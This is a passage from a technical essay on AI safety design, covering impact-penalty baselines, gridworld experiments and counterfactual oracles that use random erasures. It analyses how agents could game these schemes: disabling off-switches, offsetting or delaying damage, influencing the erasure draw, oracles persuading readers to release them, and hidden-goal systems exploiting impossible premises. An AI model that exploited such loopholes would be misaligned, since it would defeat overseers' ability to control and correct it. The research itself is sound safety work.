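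A further weakness is that the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates. An AI that could alter those estimates might lower its penalty without reducing its impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would not want to do this, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

### Excusing the effects people want

An AI with no impact would be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein exempt some effects from the penalty by conditioning on them. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a machine picks one at random if the AI doesn't start (¬X). A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. If A is the announcement that it did, the penalty compares P(V | X, A) with P(V | ¬X, A). The AI isn't penalized for making its owners rich, because they are also rich in the baseline, where the random pick happened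 to win.

Conditioning on an event after the fork is risky, as it was for rocket launches that made the news, but here the random pick protects the comparison. The machine has a one in a thousand chance of naming the winner whichever stock wins, so its success is no evidence about which stock won. The baseline therefore contains an ordinary market, and an AI that rigged the market in favour of its own pick would still incur the penalty. If the machine picked banks more often than other stocks, the baseline would contain too many worlds where banks did well.

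In another example, two AIs each work out one coordinate for a laser that has to hit an asteroid. Each AI must have a low impact if the other is assumed to be switched off. The laser misses if only one coordinate is correct, so each AI can output its own without expecting any impact, and together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each would have to condition on an event that its own observations rule out, so its behaviour could become undefined. The impact would still be defined if each robot instead used a causal model and intervened to switch the other off, because an intervention can set a variable to a value it is known not to have.

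### Null actions and departure times

The later penalties don't need a gas or any other random switch. In the general form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so β has to be small enough for the omelette to be worth the eggs, yet large enough that the agent will walk around a vase to save it.

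To compare the baselines, let s_t^(k) be the state at time t if the agent takes its actual actions for the first k steps and only the null action after that.

| Baseline | Baseline state at time t | When the alternative departs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s_0 | It doesn't: the baseline is the world as the agent found it |
| Inaction | s_t^(0) | When the agent starts |
| Stepwise inaction | s_t^(t−1) | One step ago |

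The stepwise version comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Both inaction baselines are interventions in a given transition model, and we can write them with one formula:

P(s_t | s_k, do(a_k = null, …, a_{t−1} = null))

Setting k = 0 gives the inaction baseline, and k = t − 1 gives the stepwise one. The starting-state baseline records a past fact, so it isn't really a counterfactual. It gives the same result as the inaction baseline if only the agent ever changes the world.

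None of these baselines involves searching for the closest world, so they can't include the dam from the earlier example just because a world with a dam is more like ours.

Intervening on the null action is the same as conditioning on it if the state includes everything that influences both the agent's choice and what happens next. Using a Markov decision process means assuming that it does. But a robot might tend to stand still when it hears a crash next door. If the model's state leaves out the noise, records of the robot will make standing still look like a cause of breakage. A designer who estimates the transition function from these records would repeat the hospital error.

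### How far from the baseline

The deviation measure d again requires a judgment of similarity. The model determines which alternative to use, but someone still has to define how far the actual state is from it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste. It might choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

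One simple measure asks how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under the policy π, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever getting to y under the best policy. The unreachability penalty is 1 − Reach(s; s′).

Suppose a room contains two vases, and the agent can break them but not mend them. Breaking one makes the baseline unreachable, so the penalty is 1. Breaking both also gives 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

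d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the left, only the right, or neither. The agent can reach all four from the baseline. After it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach the two states where that vase is intact, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

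Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Turner and colleagues define

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, null)|

and subtract λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s) from the task reward. Scale(s) can be the sum of the Q_i(s, null), which makes the penalty roughly independent of the units of reward. If one auxiliary goal is worth 10 while the left vase is intact, and another is worth 10 while the right vase is intact, breaking one vase gives a penalty of 10, a scale of 20 and a deduction of 0.5λ.

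Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to achieve a goal. Turner and colleagues chose this to penalize disabling the off-switch. If doing nothing leads to a shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can achieve more than it could in the baseline, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply to that increase.

### Saving the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt.

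An agent with the starting-state baseline incurs a penalty once the customer has eaten the sushi, because the sushi was there at the beginning. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which is called interference. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline did interfere. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 was the best possible performance, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. Agents with either inaction baseline left the sushi alone, because the customer eats it in the baseline too.

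The unreachability penalty also avoided interference when it used the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

A closely related fault is clinginess, the tendency of a penalized agent to keep the world, including the people in it, from changing. The inaction baseline doesn't fully remove it. Suppose a robot paints a fence, and the neighbour likes the colour and paints hers to match. If the robot had done nothing since it was switched on, both fences would still be brown. The penalty therefore counts both fences, which gives the robot a reason to stop the neighbour from seeing the first one.

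The designer could hold the neighbour's actual behaviour fixed, so that she paints her fence in the baseline as well. This breaks the rule from the bakery case of holding fixed only what the antecedent doesn't influence. The robot is no longer clingy, but it is also no longer penalised for anything it gets people to do. If it tells the neighbour that her fence has woodworm and she burns it, the fence burns in the baseline too. A designer who wants to penalise the robot for the fire but not for the paint has to say which kinds of influence on people are acceptable, because no choice of departure time settles that.

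### Putting the vase back

In another of the gridworlds, a vase sits on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. We want the agent to do that and then leave the vase alone.

An impact penalty with an inaction baseline can give an agent a higher score for putting a rescued vase back in danger than for keeping it safe. Suppose the agent loses 1 for every step at which the vase is broken in either the actual world or the baseline but intact in the other. The episode lasts 20 steps, and a vase left on the belt breaks at step 4. The agent lifts it off at step 1 and receives a reward of 50. In the baseline, the vase is broken from step 4 onwards, so an agent that leaves the vase safely on the floor loses 17 and ends up with 33. If it puts the vase back at step 2 and the vase breaks at step 6, the vase's condition differs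 from the baseline only at steps 4 and 5, and the agent ends up with 48. This is called offsetting, because the agent undoes its own effect to return to the baseline.

Now suppose the alternative branches off from the actual history one step ago, and the agent loses 1 for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. It loses 1 for lifting the vase off. Leaving the vase on the floor incurs no penalty, since it would also have stayed there if the agent had done nothing. Putting it back loses the agent another 1. The agent ends up with 49 if it leaves the vase on the floor and 48 if it puts it back, so it leaves it there.

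| | Leaves the vase on the floor | Puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 33 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 49 | 48 |

The results from Krakovna and colleagues follow this pattern. With the inaction baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability put the vase back and scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. All the penalties with the stepwise baseline did well. The deviation measure also mattered. Undiscounted relative reachability that penalizes only decreases in reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so saving it makes no state unreachable and there is nothing to offset. With a discount, saving the vase counts as a loss because the states with a broken vase are further away.

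Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty should create the same incentive, since its comparison also begins when the AI starts. One of the goals they mention is curing a person's cancer. Unless the designer excuses that effect, the AI would be penalized for the patient's survival, because she is dead in the baseline.

Offsetting isn't always bad. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, because doing so keeps the vase intact, as it is in the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. In the simplified scheme above, closing the door would add another penalty of 1, because that also changes whether the vase breaks.

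So neither departure time gives the right answer for both the belt and the door. We want the agent to keep the results of its task and undo the side effects of getting there. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests departing at the start and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that an agent that put the vase back would lose its reward. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks are never complete, and that an agent that keeps collecting reward has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph instead. The agent must leave alone whatever the completed task causes, such as the intact vase on the floor, but can undo anything else, such as the open door. This is plausible for tasks with a clear goal state, though the designer has to know the graph.

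### Effects that arrive late

The simplest stepwise baseline compares the agent's action with doing nothing only one step ahead. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. When the vase breaks four steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that last step, so the agent gets no penalty then either.

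The stepwise baseline fails the test that the agent should have no incentive to shift the baseline. It starts from the state the agent has just produced, so damage the agent has already set in motion becomes part of the baseline. The agent can't shift a baseline defined as what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start.

The usual repair is an inaction rollout, which runs the model forward with null actions from both the actual state and the baseline state and compares the results. I used a simple version of this above when I charged the agent for whether the vase would eventually break. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, the ninth in their experiments, so an effect that begins after that is free. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with less weight on the more distant ones:

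rollout value = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k · V(state after k null actions)

where V is the value of a state, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state from it. If an action lowers V permanently from step k onwards, the rollout value falls by γ^k times that loss. With γ = 0.9, damage that begins after 10 steps counts for 35% of its full amount, and damage that begins after 50 steps for 0.5%. An agent that can choose when the damage happens will therefore pay less if it waits.

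Attainable utility shows that the designer must also decide how long the null action lasts. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that people will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. An auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, so with their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. The agent can get the full 250 if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it takes the null action now and disables the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1 with the antecedent "if it had done nothing just now", but about 250 with "if it had done nothing from now on", because the agent would then be shut down.

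Rollouts with null actions can also penalize the agent for things it would never do. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't control its landing in the rollout. They suggest letting it follow its current policy after the action instead. That would be more realistic, but the penalty for one action would then depend on the rest of the agent's plan.

### When doing nothing means a crash

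Krakovna and colleagues note that when the null action would crash a self-driving car, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

A penalty on absolute changes does even worse. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 100 in total if the car stays on the road, 99 if it does so with coffee on the seats, and 0 after a crash. Careful driving then has a penalty of 100, or 99 if the agent also spills the coffee. The agent gains slightly by spilling the coffee because the spill brings the total closer to its value after a crash.

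A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start of the episode may not help. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, so that doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

Defenders of these baselines reply that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. If someone dies in an accident unrelated to the agent, the baseline includes the death, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Judging whether the default is good would require the kind of detailed human input that impact penalties are supposed to make unnecessary.

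I think this reply is right about what the baseline means but doesn't solve the problem with the car. The car would have crashed if the agent had let go of the wheel, but the passengers want to know what the agent did to the coffee compared with ordinary driving. That counterfactual has a different antecedent, "if the agent had just followed the road". Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of this kind and say it is hard to define without reference to the task. The semantics would stay the same, because the model can compute do(follow the road) as easily as do(null). But someone has to choose the baseline action, and it isn't clear that any action is the natural choice.

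### What the early experiments tested

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and found that as few as five were enough. The table shows how the choice of baseline affected the results.

| Side effect | Stepwise inaction | Inaction | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
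| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off-switch | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |

A version that used the stepwise baseline and penalized only decreases failed on the off-switch, as expected from the argument for absolute values. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed on both the off-switch and the vase.

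These results are good evidence that the baselines create the incentives described above, because each gridworld isolates one incentive. They are much weaker evidence about whether the penalties would work elsewhere. The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with perfect models of their worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model to predict the null action's effects. The experiments therefore tested how agents behave when given a correct counterfactual, not whether they can obtain one. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the best β for each gridworld separately, which a designer can't do for a world where the first serious mistake may be irreversible.

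### Penalties and baselines since 2025

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for an agent that imagines the effects of its actions before it acts. The reasons are the usual ones, that the agent is penalized only once for each action and is not penalized for doing nothing.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts attainable utility to language-model agents. In place of the Q_i, it uses scores q_i from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and compares each action a with a designated baseline action a₀(s):

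Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀(s))|

The baseline action might be to do nothing or to defer. In text-based games that offer no such option, it is the action with the fewest ethical violations. The method's guarantees assume that the baseline action never causes a loss, so here the baseline does describe what should happen, or at least what is safe. An agent driving the car couldn't use letting go of the wheel as its baseline, because that could cause a loss.

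This formula doesn't require a model of what would happen after either action, only an overseer's score for each. The penalty reflects a causal comparison if the overseer imagines the consequences well, but it reflects how suspicious the actions look if the overseer scores them on that basis. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify the semantics of the counterfactual, which leaves reviewers without a specification to inspect.

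*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) instead uses a case-level counterfactual, in a medical setting. It subtracts a harm rate from the expected outcome of each action. The harm rate is the probability that a patient does worse under the action than the same patient would have done under a reference action. In an example with four patients, giving everyone surgery at both stages produces a total outcome of 30, with a harm rate of one half. Giving surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

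The harm rate depends on the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. As in the drug trial, no data can reveal this correlation. Suppose a treatment is 1 point better than the reference on average, and outcomes under each have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The treatment then harms about 1% of patients if the correlation is 0.9, 24% if it is 0, and 30% if it is −0.9. The paper recommends trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change, but an agent needs one value before it can choose an action.

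In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) return to a world where nobody deploys the agent, and model it with a separate transition matrix instead of a null action. The difference matters when people respond to the agent's presence. If a robot stands idle in a kitchen, the cooks may wait for it to wash up, whereas they would do it themselves if there were no robot. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish between an agent that was never deployed and one that does nothing.

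Marklund and colleagues compare values rather than states. Let V^∅ be the expected value, by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. Let V^⊥ be the expected value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences, such as a city where every block has been replaced at random. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η V^⊥ + (1 − η) V^∅

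In their gridworld, V^∅ is about 7.8 and V^⊥ is 0, so anything below about 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that breaks one vase ends up slightly below V^∅, while one that saves a vase ends up above it and so has nothing to offset. However, the definition uses the designer's true preferences, which an impact penalty is supposed to do without, so it is a tool for analysing agents rather than a penalty for training them.

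Several recent tests of language-model agents check for side effects without comparing the outcome to what would have happened otherwise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers list the changes that the user has authorized, and any other change counts as a side effect. If the user asks the agent to forward an email and two emails fit the description, the list authorizes no changes, because the agent should ask which one the user means. Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

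A list of permissions is much more precise than a baseline, and it covers everything the agent might do. But somebody has to write the list for each task, and impact penalties were meant to avoid that work. The list also measures whether an action is permitted, not whether it is harmful, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges. *RLVP* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, penalizing agents for breaking stated rules, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it. In its simulated administration and customer-service tasks, the penalty nearly eliminated violations, and the agents still completed their tasks.

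The starting-state baseline is also in use again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a sandbox with 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Software compares the database before and after each run, and the agent passes only if it made the required changes and no forbidden ones. The result can serve as a training reward as well as a test score.

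Comparing against the starting state is safe in the sandbox because only the agent can directly call the tools that change the database. If it did nothing, the records would stay as they were, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. In a working company, other employees would be editing the same records. An agent trained to minimize every difference from the starting state could gain by undoing or blocking its colleagues' work, just as the agent in the restaurant gained by removing the sushi.

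Late effects are a problem for these tests too. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an audit of agents that work with business software. On tasks that only required looking something up, one kind of agent made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 cases and another in 2 of 466. Each change affected a single record. In software where one change automatically triggers others, the same mistake could spread, and a check run as soon as the agent finished could miss the later changes.

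## Reading the condition in a counterfactual oracle

An impact penalty usually has to get its baseline from a model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle instead gets its comparison from the real world, when an erasure event hides its answer.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A counterfactual oracle is meant for forecasts that can change the outcome they predict. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system predicting that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the system, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then earns full reward for accuracy.

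Sometimes several different forecasts would each make themselves true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that announces the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces p, the actual probability becomes

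f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each is exactly right after people have reacted to it.

A common way to reward forecasters is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives an honest forecast the highest expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. The bank forecast can affect whether a run happens. Under the quadratic rule, a standard choice, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. A forecast of 100% is slightly wrong, since it raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6%, but its expected score is 0.89 because nearly certain outcomes are easier to score well on. An AI that maximised its expected score would therefore make a bank run very likely, when a forecast of 10% would have kept the risk at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the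 best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

### How erasure works

Let F be the quantity the user asks about, such as a company's profit next year, and let o be the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure has four steps:

1. The user asks about F, and the oracle outputs o.
2. A random draw decides whether the erasure event E happens. Its probability is small.
3. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its operators shut it down. Only then do people read o.
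4. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits until it can measure F from a source chosen in advance, and then pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise.

As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would persuade readers to release it, and that in an ordinary design this output would earn the highest possible reward. In the counterfactual design, people read the output only after the oracle has received a reward of 0, so persuading them earns it nothing. This works only if the oracle's goal is limited to the current question, because an oracle that also valued rewards from later questions could still gain by escaping.

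To find the best answer, take the squared error as the scoring rule, so that S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Let m be E(F|E), the expected value of F when an erasure happens, and let v be the variance of F in those cases. Then

expected reward = −P(E) · [v + (m − o)²]

Since nobody reads o when E happens, the choice of o can't change m or v. It affects only the last term, which is smallest when o = m, so the best answer is E(F|E). Making erasures rarer shrinks the whole expression but doesn't change which answer is best.

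If people read every answer and the oracle earned a reward each time, both m and v would depend on o. The oracle could then increase its reward by choosing an answer that makes the world more predictable and so lowers v, which is what went wrong in the bank example.

The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. The squared-error score is never positive, so the oracle does better when no erasure happens. If a large enough constant were added to the score, it would do better when an erasure happens. Either way it would gain by influencing E, so E has to be unriggable in the sense defined for the robot with the wristbands.

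### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input is the company's identity, and it learns only from erased episodes.

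Company 20 makes 6 if nobody reads the forecast. If people read a forecast of o, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6o = 4.2 + 0.6o. The self-fulfilling forecast satisfies o = 4.2 + 0.6o, so o = 10.5.

| Forecast people read | Profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

In the experiment, the network's error on erased episodes fell to zero, so it learned to answer 6 for company 20. Its error stayed above zero on episodes where people read the answer, because every company's actual profit is then 30% higher than the forecast. If users ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error levels off at about 19.

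Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this gap as a basic fault. Someone who has read the answer is no longer in a world where nobody reads it, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. This objection is serious for an investor who wants to know next year's profit, but it matters much less for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to make themselves false. For example, a city that asks how many people a flood will kill wants the figure for the case where nobody acts on the forecast, so that it can act to prevent those deaths.

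### A condition that sometimes comes true

E(F|E) is an ordinary conditional expectation, despite the word "counterfactual" in the oracle's name. To find it, the oracle has to forecast F for the occasions when the random event E happens, which doesn't require ranking possible worlds by similarity.

On most days people read the answer, so "if nobody had read it, the profit would have been 6" has a false antecedent and nobody can check it directly. But the erased days are a random sample of all days, so the oracle's accuracy on them is good evidence about the rest. This inference depends on the oracle not knowing the result of the draw when it answers. If it could tell that no erasure was coming, every answer would earn 0, so the reward would not favour a true one.

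As in the drug trial, random selection gives averages rather than facts about individual cases. If a company's profit without a published forecast would be 2 or 10 with equal probability, the correct answer is 6, although the profit is never 6.

The erasure gives the same answer as an intervention if it meets the independence condition, which requires E to be independent of the other causes of F and to affect F only by hiding the answer. Suppose a lottery hides 1% of answers, but a power failure, also with a 1% probability, blanks the screen too and cuts company 20's profit from 6 to 2. If the system counts both as erasures, about half of all erased days have a power failure, and the best answer falls to about 4. Scoring only the answers that the lottery hid brings it back to 5.96, the average profit when nobody reads a forecast.

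An erasure can affect F in other ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. But if they also monitor those patients unusually closely, the oracle will forecast the combined result of the treatment and the monitoring.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, expresses the requirement that no information leaks as a formula. In the notation used here, for any two answers o and o′,

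P(F | E, o) = P(F | E, o′)

The automatic scoring system is a possible leak because it receives the answer. If some output could corrupt the system or change its measurement of F, the proof that o can't affect m would fail.

The same post shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system that only predicts the next observation can serve as the oracle if it receives a special message whenever an erasure happens and users ask it what follows that message. They can also ask for a prediction without the message and compare the two. For company 20, the predictions would be 6 and 10.5, and the difference of 4.5 measures how far a self-fulfilling forecast could move the profit.

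### Erased, or never built

"The answer was erased" describes a world in which somebody built an oracle, asked it a question and got a blank screen. Investors in that world know the oracle exists and may wait for its next answer before buying. A user who wants to know how the market would behave without oracles is asking about a different world.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a 2023 post by Rubi and Johannes, explains why that question is hard to use in training. If the oracle doesn't exist in the imagined world, people there have a reason to build one and ask it the same thing. Ruling out all oracles prevents this, but such a world may be too different from ours for some answers to be useful. It could still produce AI safety research, for example, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Also, no random draw can move a question into a world where oracles are impossible, so there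 would be no erased days to learn from.

Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining a world in which a much simpler oracle replaces the real one. Suppose the simple oracle always repeats last year's profit, and company 20 made 8 last year. If people read "8", the profit will be 4.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 9, so the real oracle answers 9. When people read that answer, the profit is 9.6. The error is 0.6 instead of 1.8, and the oracle still can't influence the result it is forecasting. The simple oracle could actually replace the real one on occasions chosen at random, so users could check these answers too.

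### Asking another oracle

Users who get a blank screen may put the same question to another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. Suppose E₁ is the erasure of the main oracle's answer and E₂ is the erasure of the backup's. The user wants E(F|E₁, E₂), the forecast for when nobody reads either answer. But the main oracle is rewarded whenever E₁ happens, so its best answer is E(F|E₁), the forecast for cases where people have usually read the backup's answer.

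For company 20, the backup answers 6, because it earns a reward only if both answers stay hidden. People read the 6, and the profit becomes 7.8. The main oracle's best answer is therefore 7.8, ignoring the small chance that the backup's answer is also hidden. With another backup, it would be 8.88, and as the number of backups grows, it approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to prevent.

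Two oracles can have this effect on each other even if neither is a backup. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts a world where its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. If both were asked about company 20, each would have to answer 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's answer, which is only possible if both answer 10.5. A single oracle can cause a similar problem if its users keep rephrasing a question until they get an answer.

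Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding these fixed points requires a counterfactual in which oracles can't exist. That seems too strong if one operator runs all the oracles, because a single draw could hide every answer to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke already let one erasure cover several questions, adding up the scores. But competing companies would have to agree to share a draw, and a company that broke the agreement would get its answers while the others had none.

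### The cost of rare erasures

An oracle that learns only from erased answers learns slowly. In the company experiment, the input gives the network little basis for inferring one company's profit from another's, so it needs at least one erased episode for each company. If the questions arrive at random, it takes about 100 erasures on average to cover all 26 companies. With an erasure probability of 1%, that means about 10,000 questions, or 27 years at one question a day.

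Raising the probability to 10% cuts this to less than three years but hides one answer in ten. People may refuse to let a lottery hide the answers to some urgent questions, such as whether a new virus will spread. If they override the lottery for those questions, the oracle never receives a reward on them, and the quality of its answers depends on how well it generalises from less urgent ones.

### Erasures that happen only in a model

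One could avoid this drawback by imagining the erasure instead of carrying it out. Everitt and colleagues represent the oracle as a twin network in which the reward depends only on the copy of the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

With the right equations, a designer could use such a model to score answers that people did read. If they read "6" and company 20 made 7.8, the equations give a profit without the forecast of (7.8 − 0.6 × 6) / 0.7 = 6. But suppose the designer believes that forecasts add 50% of their value to the profit, when they really add 60%. The same calculation then gives 6.86. For an answer o, the estimate is 6 + o/7, so it again depends on the answer, and the oracle scores best by answering 7. A mistake in the model therefore gives the oracle some influence over its own target. Actually erasing the answer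 prevents this, even if nobody knows the 60% figure.

Holtman's oracle also uses imagined erasures. It learns a model of the real world from its records, then plans in a modified copy where people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best predicts what happens in that copy and displays the same answer in the real world. Holtman says this is difficult because the learned model has to predict the effects of blank screens, which never appear in the records. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as exploration, meaning actions taken partly to learn their effects.

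Holtman suggests learning instead from occasions when people asked about something else and got an answer that gave them no information about the current question. This might work for a question about rainfall and another about a football match. It is riskier for questions about two companies in the same industry, because investors can learn something about one from a forecast for the other. Someone has to make a causal judgment about which questions are unrelated.

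### Conditions with almost no probability

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities but have no goals in the world. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask it how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes the output immediately.

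If that assumption has probability zero, answering the question requires dividing by zero, as in the bakery's contract. Bengio and colleagues point out that any answer then satisfies the training objective equally well. They worry that a system with a hidden goal could use this freedom to choose answers that influence people. They therefore propose rejecting questions with impossible premises, and also those with extremely unlikely ones, especially if the answer could lead to harm. Another copy of the system could check whether revealing an answer would do harm.

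The filter may reject the assumption it is supposed to protect, that someone deleted the answer, because this is extremely unlikely if the operators always show users the answers. If the assumption gets through, the system may infer that something unusual happened, such as a power failure or a scandal at the laboratory, and include the effects in its forecast, which repeats the hospital error. Actually deleting some answers would help with both problems. A lottery that deletes one answer in a thousand gives the assumption a definite probability, and if other deletions are much rarer, the lottery explains nearly every deletion.

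A later version of the proposal uses interventions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to answer questions of the form "how likely is y if we set the published forecast to q?" Setting the forecast may change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past, which prevents the inference to a scandal. The predictor must have learned causal relations to do this, so they suggest training it on examples from causal models and setting up small cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome.

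Separate software, called a scaffold, then looks for a forecast that is still correct after people have read it. For company 20, this is 10.5, the forecast that Armstrong and O'Rourke's design avoids. Where several forecasts qualify, as in the bank example, the scaffold chooses by rules that people wrote and can inspect. The design keeps the unread answer as a baseline because a safety check estimates how much publishing the forecast would raise the probability of harm compared with publishing nothing.

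Heitzig wants to remove the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts by having the oracle report the smallest set of values that stays correct however readers narrow it down. If answers have to be intervals, and announcing an interval never provokes a reaction outside the range that its individual values would provoke, the set often runs from the outcome without an answer to the fixed point that people would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. For company 20 that is 6 to 10.5, which includes both the counterfactual oracle's answer and the self-fulfilling one. However, calculating the set requires information about how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published, and erasures only show what happens when there is no forecast.

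### Whether the predictor is blind to its influence

The reward formula determines which answer scores best, but training may produce a system that works differently. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world it is forecasting. An oracle that forecasts a counterfactual world isn't necessarily consequence-blind. Similarly, a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight may choose the answer that will impress their friends, even though the question is about a fictional world. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

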